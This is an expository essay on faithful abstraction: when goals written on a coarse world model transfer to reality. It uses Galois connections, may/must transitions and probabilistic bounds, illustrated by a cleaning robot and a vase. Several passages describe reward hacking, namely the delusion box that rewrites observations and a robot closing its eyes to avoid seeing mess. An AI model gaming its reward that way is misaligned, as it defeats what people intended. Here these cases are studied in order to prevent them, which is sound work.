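# When an abstract world model is faithful enough for values defined on it to transfer

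## What does it take for a value written on a model to hold in the world?

A world model is a learned description of an environment that an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. The agent can compare predicted futures before it acts, and engineers now build robots, driving systems and game-playing programs this way. Every world model treats some situations that differ in reality as the same, and a goal written in the model's terms can refer only to the distinctions the model keeps. The problem of faithful abstraction is to determine when an agent that does well by such a goal also does well by what people wanted. The theories of Galois connections and bisimulation metrics give exact answers to parts of this problem. Computer scientists use Galois connections to reason about programs from simplified descriptions of them, and bisimulation metrics measure how differently two states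 of a probabilistic system behave.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as two parts. An encoder turns the history of observations and actions into an internal state, and a predictor gives the probabilities of the next internal state, observation and reward for each action. The internal state is a summary of the history and need not match the physical state. Whether it is good enough depends on what the agent has to work out from it. MuZero, a planning system from DeepMind, learned a model that predicts rewards, future returns and good moves without reconstructing its observations. But *Towards Safe World Models* points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent must know to choose between safe actions.

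### Why anyone would write a goal on a learned model

It is simpler to define the goal on the agent's sensor readings, which need no model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the standard objection, that a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing messes might just close its eyes. Ring and Orseau had already generalized the objection in 2011 with the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. If the reward is part of those observations, the box lets the agent collect the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while working without it earns less than 1 on average. Once the agent is confident enough that the box exists, using it has the higher expected return.

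Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, a paper submitted in 2011, proposed a way round this. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from its history. It then computes utility on the internal states of that model, averaging over the internal histories that could have produced what it saw:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) works through an example in which the environment has three hidden on-off variables. They follow a fixed pattern, with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. The agent can observe two of the variables, and it scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also use a "delusion box" to overwrite its observations. Hibbard puts the agent's accuracy at 99% when it leaves its observations intact and 50% when it overwrites them, so the agent does not use the delusion box.

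Hibbard demonstrates this with an example but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The example also favors the claim, because the agent earns its score by guessing a hidden variable, which makes observation directly useful. A robot whose goal is a clean room has a simpler reason not to cover its camera: its model predicts that the dirt would still be there. But that reason holds only if the model represents the state of the room separately from what the camera shows.

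The proposal requires the designer to write the goal before the model exists, as a description such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent must match the description to some structure in whatever model it learns. Hibbard grants that the match may fail, and the agent may have to repeat it when a new model replaces the old one. Mistakes in the model also become mistakes in the goal. In Hibbard's example, an agent that models a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. Writing the goal on the model removes one reason for an agent to fool its own sensors, but whether the goal holds in the world then depends on how accurate the model is.

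### States, policies and the abstraction map

The usual setting for making this exact is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for each step. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Following it produces a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its expected return is

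J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

An abstraction map φ sends each state of a detailed MDP (the concrete model) to the state that stands for it in a smaller MDP with the same actions (the coarse model). Concrete states that share a coarse state form a block. Every concrete state lies in exactly one block, so the blocks form a partition. To define the coarse model's rewards and transition probabilities, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, give each concrete state a weight within its block, with the weights in a block adding up to 1, and take weighted averages of the concrete rewards and transition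 probabilities. Different weights give different coarse models from the same map.

To carry out a coarse policy in the concrete model, an agent in state s looks up φ(s) and does what the policy prescribes there. Goals translate the same way. If a designer writes a function U that gives the reward for reaching each coarse state, the reward for reaching a concrete state s is U(φ(s)). This combined function, written U∘φ, has the same value for every state in a block, so whoever writes U is assuming, knowingly or not, that differences inside a block do not matter.

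### A robot, a room and a vase

Consider a cleaning robot that makes one decision, whether to clean carefully or fast. The concrete model has a start state and three outcomes that the robot can reach:

| Outcome | Chance if careful | Chance if fast | Coarse state | U∘φ | What people want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, vase intact | 0.8 | 0.5 | clean | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, vase broken | 0 | 0.5 | clean | 1 | 0 |
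| Dirty, vase intact | 0.2 | 0 | dirty | 0 | 0 |

The coarse model has only the states start, clean and dirty. Its designer gave clean a value of 1 and dirty a value of 0, and discounting doesn't matter because there is only one step. In this model, fast always leads to clean and careful does so 80% of the time, so fast scores 1.0, careful scores 0.8, and the robot chooses fast. But people want a clean room with the vase intact, and by that measure fast scores 0.5 and careful 0.8. Choosing fast therefore loses 0.3, more than a third of the 0.8 the robot could have achieved.

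### Three strengths of transfer

An intended value transfers if ranking policies by the coarse model agrees with ranking them by that value in the world. Write Ĵ(π) for the expected return that the coarse model predicts for a policy, and J*(π) for what the policy would really bring by the intended value. The agreement can then be of three strengths:

- **Equal returns:** Ĵ(π) = J*(π) for every policy.
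- **Returns within ε:** Ĵ(π) and J*(π) differ by at most some stated ε, for every policy.
- **Same ranking:** Ĵ puts one policy above another exactly when J* does.

Equal returns imply the other two conditions. Returns within ε are a weaker condition, but they still limit how much return we can lose by using the model to choose a policy. Let π be the policy that the coarse model ranks highest and π′ any other policy. Then J*(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π′) − ε ≥ J*(π′) − 2ε. The chosen policy therefore has a true return at most 2ε below the best, and the model can misorder two policies only if their true returns are within 2ε of each other.

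A model can rank policies correctly even when its returns are far from the true ones. A coarse model that doubles the true return of every policy still picks the right one, but it doesn't help us decide whether even the best policy is good enough to run. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, argue that ranking is nonetheless the natural standard for safety. Their test is slightly looser than the one above. A model fails only if it gives one policy a strictly higher return than another when the true order is strictly the reverse, so a model that ties two policies whose true returns differ still passes.

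The robot example fails on ranking. The coarse model is exactly right about "careful" and overrates "fast" by 0.5, so the smallest valid ε is 0.5. The 2ε guarantee then allows a loss of 1, the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1.

Guarantees that allow an error of ε also weaken quickly as the agent looks further ahead. Abel and colleagues study merging states whose optimal returns differ by at most ε for every action. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy for the merged model loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in return when the agent follows it in the concrete model. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this bound is 200ε. The largest possible return is then 10, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.05.

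### Three gaps between the coarse model and what people intended

Abel and colleagues' bound compares two MDPs, both mathematical objects. A guarantee that a goal written on the coarse model achieves what people intended must cover three gaps, and a bound of this kind covers only one of them.

**From the coarse model to the concrete model.** Values transfer across this step when the coarse model predicts the same returns for U as the concrete model does for U∘φ. Suppose the concrete model distinguished bare floors from carpets, and fast cleaning worked every time on a bare floor but only 60% of the time on carpet. A coarse model that merged the two starting states and put all its weight on the bare floor would still give fast cleaning a return of 1.0. In a carpeted room, the concrete model would give it 0.6, below the 0.8 for careful cleaning. Because both models are formal, we can prove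 whether their returns match, using tools such as Galois connections and bisimulation metrics.

**From the concrete model to the world.** On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the false alarm. A proof shows that a program agrees with its specification, but people write both in terms of the same model, and this model left out the moon. Smith adds that simulation cannot show that a program will work in the world either, because a simulation also runs inside a model.

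Advocates of proof accept that a guarantee about a model may not hold in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers to supply a proof or a probability bound that an AI system meets a written safety specification, and they define this guarantee relative to a world model. If a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one in a thousand chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. They reply that any safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but explicit assumptions can still be false, and a model can also depend on assumptions that nobody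 thought to write down.

**From the value written down to the value intended.** Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. This provably meets the specification, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1. Even if the next version excludes 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) studies the same problem for rewards. It calls a written reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another under the written reward but lower under the true reward. Its example is also a cleaning robot, one that chooses which rooms to clean, and one of the errors it considers is leaving information out of the robot's reward.

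If a certificate bounds the error across each of the three gaps separately, the total error is at most the sum of the bounds, so three small bounds give one fairly small bound. But someone who sees only that two policies are ranked in the wrong order cannot tell which gap caused the error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that whenever a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would also reverse it, even with correct transitions. The converse is false, because some rewards are so simple that no change in the transitions affects the ranking.

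In the robot example, scoring the concrete model by U∘φ gives fast 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and careful 0.8, exactly as in the coarse model, so the coarse-to-concrete gap is closed at the strongest of the three strengths. If the probabilities in the table are also those of the real room, the concrete model is right about the world, and the whole error of 0.5 comes from the gap between the value written down, "clean", and the value intended, "clean with the vase intact". More data or a better predictor would not shrink this error. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to be detailed enough to express the specification. The coarse model is not, because both clean outcomes share a coarse state and no choice of U can give them different numbers.

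## What does a Galois connection guarantee about a coarse model?

A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has more than 18 quintillion possible inputs, too many to test one by one. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) sets out a general way to prove facts about such programs. An analyser runs the program on descriptions, such as "x is positive", instead of on particular numbers. A pair of maps called a Galois connection relates each description to the numbers it fits, which lets us prove that the analyser's conclusions hold for every real run. The mathematics requires only states and transitions, so it also applies to a robot's model of a room.

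### Two maps and one law

A partial order is a relation ≤ that works like "at most", except that some pairs may not be comparable. In the standard example, sets of states are ordered by inclusion, so {3} is below {3, 7}, but {3} and {7} are not comparable. Smaller sets describe the system's possible state more precisely. Coarse descriptions are also partially ordered, with more precise ones lower down.

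The abstraction function α sends a set of concrete states to a coarse description. The concretisation function γ sends a description back to the set of all concrete states that it fits. The two form a Galois connection if, for every set c and every description a,

α(c) ≤ a if and only if c ≤ γ(a)

The right-hand side means that a fits every state in c. The left-hand side means that α(c) is at least as precise as a. Because the two sides are equivalent, α(c) is the most precise description that fits every state in c. Ranzato and Tapparo point out in *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* that each map determines the other, so once a designer has fixed what every description means, α is fixed too.

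A coarse model might describe a set of integers as "none", "negative", "zero", "positive" or "any". Here α({3, 7}) is "positive", and α({−1, 5}) is "any", because no narrower description fits both numbers. Applying γ to "positive" gives all the positive integers, not just 3 and 7. Applying α and then γ can add states to a set but never removes any.

The abstraction map φ from the robot example automatically gives a Galois connection. For a set S of concrete states, α(S) is the set of coarse states φ(s) for s in S. For a set T of coarse states, γ(T) is the set of concrete states that φ maps into T. So α({clean with vase intact}) is {clean}, and γ({clean}) contains both the clean state with the vase intact and the one with it broken.

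### Coarse steps that never miss an outcome

Let f be the function that takes a set of concrete states to the set of states the system might be in one step later. A coarse step f# is valid, or sound, if for every description a

f(γ(a)) ≤ γ(f#(a))

This means that if the system can go from a state that fits a to a new state, the description f#(a) fits the new state. By the law above, this is equivalent to α(f(γ(a))) ≤ f#(a). The function α∘f∘γ therefore meets the condition and is at least as precise as any other valid step. We compute it by expanding the description into concrete states, letting each one take a step, and describing the results.

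Even the best valid step can be imprecise. Ranzato and Tapparo give the example of adding −1 and 1. The sum is 0, but an analyser that tracks only signs has to add "negative" to "positive", and the most precise valid result it can return is "any". No better rule for addition would help, because the sign of the sum depends on the sizes of the numbers, which the analyser doesn't track. Validity alone is easy to achieve, because a step that always returns "any" is also valid.

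Validity survives repetition. If f# is valid, then

f(f(γ(a))) ≤ f(γ(f#(a))) ≤ γ(f#(f#(a)))

The first inequality holds because f never returns fewer states when we give it more, and the second follows from applying validity again, to f#(a). The same argument covers any number of steps. The bound of Abel and colleagues grows as the agent looks further ahead, but when the analyser repeats a valid coarse step, the descriptions stay true, though they may become vaguer.

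Many systems have no fixed number of steps, so we also need a result for runs of any length. Let I be the set of starting states and let F(X) = I ∪ f(X). The set of all reachable states is the least fixed point of F, the smallest X for which F(X) = X. Suppose F# is valid for F and the analyser finds a description a with F#(a) ≤ a. Then

F(γ(a)) ≤ γ(F#(a)) ≤ γ(a)

So γ(a) contains every starting state, and no step leads out of it. Every reachable state is therefore in γ(a), even if runs go on forever.

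*The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) works through a loop of this kind. The program starts with x = −4 and z = 0. While x is below 5, it sets z to x·x and then adds 1 to x. The descriptions are intervals. If a bound keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with infinity instead of following the loop round by round. This step, called widening, gives "x is at least −4 and z is anything". One more pass through the loop tightens this to x between −4 and 5 and z between −16 and 16. The interval for z includes negative numbers, even though z is always a square, because interval arithmetic allows the two factors in x·x to have different values.

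Reasoning by cases can fail when descriptions are coarse. The square of any negative or positive number is positive. But the narrowest sign description that covers both cases is "any", which also covers 0, and the square of 0 is not positive. Baldan and colleagues therefore let an analyser combine separate cases only when the combined description covers nothing beyond what the separate ones cover. Sets of blocks automatically meet this condition, but vaguer vocabularies often do not.

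### The guarantee runs in one direction

A coarse model of this type has a transition from one block to another whenever some state in the first can move to some state in the second, so every concrete run has a matching coarse run. If no coarse run reaches a bad state, no concrete run does. Computer scientists call such a model an over-approximation, because it may contain runs that match no concrete run.

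These extra runs are why "something good can be reached" does not carry over. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) illustrates the failure with a counter x that goes up or down by 1 at each step. Suppose it starts at 0 and the coarse model records only its sign. The coarse model allows the run zero, positive, positive, zero, so the counter seems able to return to 0 in three steps. The real counter cannot do this, because after three steps it is always at an odd number. Each coarse transition is possible by itself, but the second leaves the counter at 2, and the third can only start from 1.

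Extra runs in a coarse model can only make a safety checker more cautious, because it checks whether any run goes wrong. But a planner looks for a run that goes right, so extra runs can give it plans that won't work. For example, a hallway might have a step that the robot cannot climb, with a charger on the far side. If the coarse model has one state for the whole hallway, it contains the plan "kitchen, hallway, charger", but a robot that enters from the near side gets stuck and runs out of power.

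A checker that uses a coarse model can raise false alarms. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model of a car at a traffic light. The coarse analysis proves that the car never drives on red. It fails to prove that whenever the light is green the car is driving at the next step, although this is also true. The coarse vocabulary cannot describe the two green states alone, so the analyser has to include other states, some of which lead to a stopped car.

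A person can often tell a false alarm from a real one, because the alarm comes with a run of the coarse model that leads to the bad state. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (König, Rensink and colleagues, 2025) checks whether that run also exists in the concrete system. In its example, a system for extending lists, the first alarm was real because the initial condition allowed an odd kind of starting list, from which one step produced an error.

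Patrick Cousot (2008), in an overview also called *Abstract Interpretation*, explains why false alarms are hard to eliminate. No automatic tool that checks a non-trivial property of programs in general can always finish without ever giving a false assurance or raising a false alarm. Engineers have still built analysers that raise very few false alarms on particular families of programs. Whether a coarse analysis is complete, meaning that it loses nothing, depends on both the property and the blocks.

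A sound analysis provides less than any of the three strengths of transfer described earlier. It divides policies into those it has proved safe and those it has not, without ranking them, and the second group can include safe policies.

### May and must transitions

To prove that something can happen, we need an under-approximation, a model that contains only behaviour the concrete system really has. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) describes the same contrast between two kinds of program logic, where over-approximation shows that certain runs do not exist and under-approximation shows that certain runs do. Programmers use under-approximation to confirm bugs. But finding no bug in an under-approximation is not evidence that the program is safe, because the model may have left the bug out.

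Under-approximations tend to be less informative than over-approximations. If x can only be 3 or 7, the only sign description that includes no impossible values is "none". *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2023) points to similar results for many classic kinds of description.

A coarse model can also keep both sorts of information side by side, by having two kinds of transition. De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan (2004), in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, define them as follows:

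- **May transition from A to B:** at least one concrete state in A can move to some state in B.
- **Must transition from A to B:** every concrete state in A can move to some state in B.

The hallway has a may transition to the charger but no must transition, because the robot cannot reach the charger from the near side. A planner that used only must transitions would not have relied on getting from the hallway to the charger.

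But must transitions can be too strict. Suppose each side of the hallway had its own charger, and the coarse model had a separate state for each one. The robot could always reach a charger, but neither charger would be reachable from every position in the hallway, so the hallway would still have no must transition to either one. De Alfaro and colleagues solve this by letting a must transition lead to a set of coarse states. The hallway then has a must transition to {near charger, far charger}, and a planner may use it if both members of the set are acceptable.

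Dams, Gerth and Grumberg (1997), in *Abstract Interpretation of Reactive Systems*, prove that with two transition relations of this sort, a property that mixes "on every run" with "on some run" holds in the concrete model if it holds in the coarse one. However, sometimes neither a property nor its negation holds in the coarse model. De Alfaro and colleagues call this third answer "unknown". Adding detail to the model can change "unknown" to "true" or "false", but it can never reverse a "true" or "false" answer.

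### Which goals need which transitions

Dams and colleagues classify properties by two questions: whether they concern every run or some run, and whether they require that something always holds or that something eventually happens. Applied to goals, and with two mixed cases added, this gives:

| Goal | Example | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every run avoids harm | The vase never breaks | May transitions |
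| Every run reaches the goal | The room always ends up clean | May transitions, and a proof that no run stalls |
| Some run reaches the goal | The robot can get to its charger | Must transitions |
| Some run avoids harm forever | The robot can keep working without going flat | Must transitions |
| Recovery is always possible | Wherever the robot gets to, it can still return to its charger | Both |
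| The agent can force the result | The robot can reach its charger whatever people in the house do | Must transitions for the robot's moves, may transitions for everyone else's |

The second row needs more than the first because a run can fail to reach a goal by stopping or looping. For example, suppose a program subtracts 1 from a positive number until it reaches 0. In the sign model, "positive" can lead to "positive" again, so a coarse run may never reach "zero". The usual remedy, which Cousot (2023) also describes, is to add a variant function, a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever, such as the number in this program.

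A claim about achieving a goal can, like a claim about avoiding harm, cover every run. Once an agent has a fixed policy, we may be able to use an over-approximation to prove that the policy always achieves the goal. A planner, however, tries to establish that the agent has some way to achieve the goal, which means showing that a suitable run or policy exists. An over-approximation that is reliable for checking a finished plan can therefore be unreliable for finding one.

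### The robot and the vase again

To analyse the cleaning robot this way, we drop the probabilities and keep only the outcomes that each action can have. Cleaning fast leads from the start to {clean}. Neither of the two concrete states in γ({clean}) has a dirty room, so the analysis proves that cleaning fast never leaves the room dirty. But the vase is broken in one of them, so the analysis cannot prove that the vase survives. The alarm it raises is a true one, since cleaning fast can break the vase.

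Cleaning carefully leads to {clean, dirty}, and γ({clean, dirty}) contains all three outcomes, including the broken vase. So the analysis flags both actions as possibly breaking the vase, although cleaning carefully never does. It does not wrongly classify either action as safe, but it also gives the robot no reason to prefer the safe one.

Dams and colleagues let a coarse state carry a label only if the label is true of every concrete state it stands for. This rule would have exposed the designer's mistake of valuing every clean outcome alike. "Clean" covers outcomes with the vase intact and outcomes with it broken, so it can carry neither label. The robot was misled when it maximised a reward defined on these coarse states, but a sound analysis using the same states would have returned "unknown" for whether the vase was intact.

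This assumes that the concrete model includes the vase. Cousot defines soundness relative to a formal description of what the system does, so the guarantee covers only the step from the concrete model to the coarse one. If the concrete model had recorded only whether the room was clean, γ({clean}) would contain a single state, and nobody could use the model to state the requirement that the vase survive. Fast cleaning would then pass the analysis without raising an alarm.

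Putting the vase in the concrete model restores the alarm, but the alarm does not indicate how likely the vase is to break. The analysis records only which outcomes are possible, so it would raise the same alarm if fast cleaning broke the vase once in a million runs instead of half the time.

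## Can the guarantee be extended from yes-or-no properties to how good a plan is?

Whether a plan can break the vase is a yes-or-no question, but choosing between plans usually requires knowing how likely each one is to succeed. A coarse model can help if it gives each block a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Wachter and Zhang (2010), in *Best Probabilistic Transformers*, showed how to compute such ranges for a Markov decision process. They use one Galois connection for the lower bound and another for the upper, and the true probability of success always lies between these bounds.

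### Two Galois connections

A valuation w gives every concrete state a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability of reaching a goal from that state. We write w ≤ w′ if w(s) ≤ w′(s) for every state s. A coarse valuation v gives a number to each block instead. Three maps connect the two kinds:

- **Lower abstraction:** αˡ(w)(B) is the infimum of w(s) over the states s in block B, which is the smallest value if the block is finite.
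- **Upper abstraction:** αᵘ(w)(B) is the supremum, or the largest value if the block is finite.
- **Concretisation:** γ(v)(s) = v(φ(s)), so every state receives its block's number.

If a block's three states have the values 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, its lower abstraction is 0.3 and its upper abstraction is 0.8.

Each abstraction forms a Galois connection with γ, which here means that for all w and v

αᵘ(w) ≤ v if and only if w ≤ γ(v)

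αˡ(w) ≥ v if and only if w ≥ γ(v)

The first line holds because w ≤ γ(v) means that every state's value is at most its block's number v(B), which is true exactly when the supremum over each block is at most v(B). The second line follows in the same way from the infimum. Its inequalities are reversed because the order represents precision, and a larger lower bound is more precise. So αᵘ(w) and αˡ(w) are the tightest upper and lower bounds on w that use only one number per block.

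### From one step to a whole plan

To find the best probability of reaching a goal, we work backwards. Let f be the function that turns a valuation w into the values one step earlier. It sets f(w)(s) to 1 if s is a goal state and to 0 if no run from s can reach the goal. For every other state,

f(w)(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · w(s′)

If we start with 0 everywhere and apply f repeatedly, we get the best probability of reaching the goal within a growing number of steps. These probabilities rise towards p, the best probability of ever reaching the goal, which is the least fixed point of f.

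The coarse versions of f follow the same recipe as the best valid step for sets of states. They copy the blocks' numbers to the states, take one step and abstract the result:

fˡ = αˡ ∘ f ∘ γ and fᵘ = αᵘ ∘ f ∘ γ

Let ℓ and u be the least fixed points of fˡ and fᵘ. The theorem is that

γ(ℓ) ≤ p ≤ γ(u)

The proof needs one general fact, due to the logician Alfred Tarski. If a function never returns less when we give it more, its least fixed point is below every w that satisfies f(w) ≤ w. For the upper bound, applying αᵘ and then γ never lowers a value, so

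f(γ(u)) ≤ γ(αᵘ(f(γ(u)))) = γ(fᵘ(u)) = γ(u)

and therefore p ≤ γ(u). For the lower bound, applying αˡ and then γ never raises a value, so γ(αˡ(p)) ≤ p and

fˡ(αˡ(p)) = αˡ(f(γ(αˡ(p)))) ≤ αˡ(f(p)) = αˡ(p)

Tarski's fact, now applied to fˡ, gives ℓ ≤ αˡ(p), and so γ(ℓ) ≤ γ(αˡ(p)) ≤ p.

The proof doesn't rely on f taking a maximum over actions. Taking the minimum instead gives a range for the lowest probability of reaching the goal, and allowing only the actions that one policy takes gives a range for that policy's probability. The ranges hold for runs of any length and need no discount factor, but they can be as wide as 0 to 1.

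David Monniaux had already applied abstract interpretation to Markov decision processes. But Wachter and Zhang point out that his framework gives only upper bounds, so it can show that a failure is unlikely but not that a success is likely. Two different coarse descriptions in it can also have the same meaning. Each is then at least as precise as the other, which a partial order allows only if they are equal. Without a partial order there is no Galois connection, and so no way to define the most precise valid step.

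### The robot's ranges

Suppose the cleaning robot's goal is a clean room with the vase intact. The clean block contains a state with the vase intact, which has value 1, and a state with the vase broken, which has value 0, so the block's range is 0 to 1. The dirty block has value 0. Careful cleaning reaches the clean block with probability 0.8, so its range is 0 to 0.8. Fast cleaning always reaches the clean block, so its range is 0 to 1.

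| Plan | One clean block | Clean block split by vase | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fast | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best available | 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The ranges in the second column are correct, but they overlap, so they don't show which plan is better. Their upper ends, 0.8 and 1, are the returns that the designer's original model predicted. The designer had given "clean" a value of 1, which in effect scored the block by its best state. Scoring by the best state is the upper abstraction of what people wanted.

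Even if fast cleaning broke the vase only once in a million runs, the model with one clean block would still give that plan a range of 0 to 1. Splitting the block would raise fast cleaning to 0.999999 and make it the better plan.

In this tiny example, the split restores the whole concrete model. But if the concrete model also recorded which of a hundred positions the robot stopped in, a coarse model with four states (start, clean and intact, clean and broken, and dirty) would still give exact values.

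### An opponent inside each block

For a finite model, we can write out the coarse step for the lower bound as

fˡ(v)(B) = min_{s in B} max_a Σ_B′ T(s, a, B′) · v(B′)

where T(s, a, B′) is the total probability of moving from s into block B′. This is one round of a game. An opponent picks a concrete state in the block, the agent picks an action, and chance picks the next block. For the upper bound, we replace the minimum with a maximum, so that the opponent becomes an ally.

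Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker introduced this game in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (2006). Wachter and Zhang later proved that when the goal is a union of whole blocks, the game's rounds compute the best valid coarse steps, meaning that no other valid step on the same blocks can give tighter bounds. The robot's model with one clean block does not meet this condition, because only part of the block is a goal, but the theorem about fixed points still covers it.

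The game keeps the agent's choices separate from the uncertainty introduced by merging states. In a small example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.79 under the worst policy and 0.95 under the best. The game gives a range of 0.70 to 0.89 for the worst and 0.89 to 1 for the best. If a single player made both kinds of choice, we could conclude only that both probabilities lie between 0.70 and 1, and we couldn't tell whether the range was wide because the policies differed or because the model was too coarse. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Monerau, 2012) later built a more general framework on a related separation. It treats all of a program's random choices as if they were drawn before the program starts, then applies an ordinary analysis to what remains.

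The opponent may pick a different concrete state each time a run enters a block, even if no real run could do this. The bounds can therefore be loose for the same reason the sign model of a counter allowed an impossible return to 0.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove the bounds not only for probabilities but also for the expected total reward that an agent collects before it reaches a goal. Their main test was Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device joining a network pick an address and check that no other device is using it. With eight existing devices and 64 addresses, the concrete model had 838,905 states and the coarse one had 881. The shortest expected time to finish was 8.145 seconds, and the coarse model gave bounds of 8.109 and 8.219 seconds. However, they chose the blocks by hand using their knowledge of the protocol, for example by merging all the free addresses into one.

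### Splitting the blocks with wide ranges

The width of a range shows where a coarse model needs more detail. Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, turn this into an automatic procedure:

1. Start with very few blocks, such as the initial state, the goal states and everything else.
2. Compute the lower and upper bounds, and stop if they are close enough.
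3. Otherwise, find a block in which the opponent picks one state for the lower bound and a different one for the upper bound. Separate the states that behave like each pick, and go back to step 2.

If the bounds differ anywhere, at least one block of the kind needed in step 3 exists, so the procedure can continue. Kattenbelt and colleagues prove that splitting a block never loosens the bounds. For a finite model the procedure always ends, because if every block contained a single state, the game would be the concrete model itself and the bounds would be equal. The procedure also never separates two states that earn the same rewards and move to the same groups of states with the same probabilities.

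An example from Wachter and Zhang shows how much detail the procedure can leave out. A program sets a counter to either 2 or 1,000. In each round it subtracts 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise it stops permanently. The goal is to reach 0. Starting at 2 is the best choice and succeeds with probability 0.3² = 0.09.

If the coarse model records only whether the counter is at least 1, the range is 0 to 0.3, because the opponent can either place the counter at 1, which is one success from the goal, or keep it above 0 forever. Giving the value 1 its own block narrows the range to 0 to 0.09, and giving 2 its own block makes it exactly 0.09. The block "3 or more" still has a range of 0 to 0.027, but even 0.027 is worse than 0.09, so the coarse model never has to distinguish the numbers from 3 to 1,000.

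Kattenbelt and colleagues ran the procedure on models of five network and distributed protocols until the bounds differed by less than 0.01%. It reduced a version of Zeroconf from 2,092,513 states to 855 in 128 rounds of splitting, which took 55 minutes. It also reduced a randomised consensus protocol from 1,257,216 states to 4,144, but this took nine and a half hours. Their prototype also had to build the whole concrete model first.

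Kattenbelt (2010), in *Automated Quantitative Software Verification*, avoided that step by building games directly from source code, and analysed network programs with about 1,000 lines of C. Two 32-bit variables alone give such a program about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible states. He notes that constructing the games often takes a lot of computation. Wachter and Zhang reduce the computation by abstracting each command of a program separately, which keeps the bounds valid but can make them looser. On eight models, their tool PASS brought the two bounds to within a millionth of each other. The previous version, designed mainly for upper bounds, returned a lower bound of 0 for four of the eight.

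Refinement can use only the distinctions the concrete model contains. If the concrete model did not include the vase, fast cleaning would have a range of 1 to 1 for the goal "clean", and the procedure would stop immediately.

The goal must also take into account the distinctions that the concrete model records. If the model records whether the vase is intact but the designer still writes the goal as "clean", a clean state has value 1 whether the vase is intact or broken. The range is again a single point, which gives no grounds for splitting the block. If the designer writes "clean and intact", the procedure separates the two states in its first step, when it puts the goal states in their own block. A narrow range is therefore evidence about only one of the three gaps, the one between the coarse and concrete models.

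Scoring becomes harder when a block contains states that nobody has thought about. The cautious choice is to give such a state the range 0 to 1. Splitting the block then isolates the state, but only a judgement about the state's value can narrow its range.

### Planning by the lower bound

An agent that has only ranges could choose the policy with the highest lower bound. Write J(π) for the true value of a policy π in the concrete model, and low(π) and high(π) for the ends of its range. Let π be the policy with the highest lower bound and π* the policy that is truly best. Then

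J(π*) − J(π) ≤ high(π*) − low(π) ≤ high(π*) − low(π*)

The second step holds because low(π) is at least low(π*). So the agent loses at most the width of the best policy's range, however wide the other ranges are. It also knows before acting that its policy achieves at least low(π). Choosing a policy by its upper bound gives no such minimum, and in the robot example it leads to fast cleaning.

The drawback is that the agent treats every uncertain outcome as the worst possibility. With a single clean block, both of the robot's plans have a lower bound of 0, so it has no reason to prefer either to doing nothing. Suppose people also give a dirty room with an intact vase a small value of 0.1. Doing nothing then has a guaranteed value of 0.1. The lower bound for careful cleaning is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, because the lower abstraction counts every clean room as one with a broken vase. The robot therefore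 leaves the room dirty, although the true expected value of careful cleaning is 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82.

Planning by the lower bound does not always favour the plan that people would call careful. Suppose instead that a dirty room is worth 0 and a clean room with a broken vase is worth 0.3. The framework can handle such in-between values, because a state worth 0.3 is equivalent to one that leads to the goal with probability 0.3. The results are:

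| Plan | Lower bound | Upper bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fast | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 |

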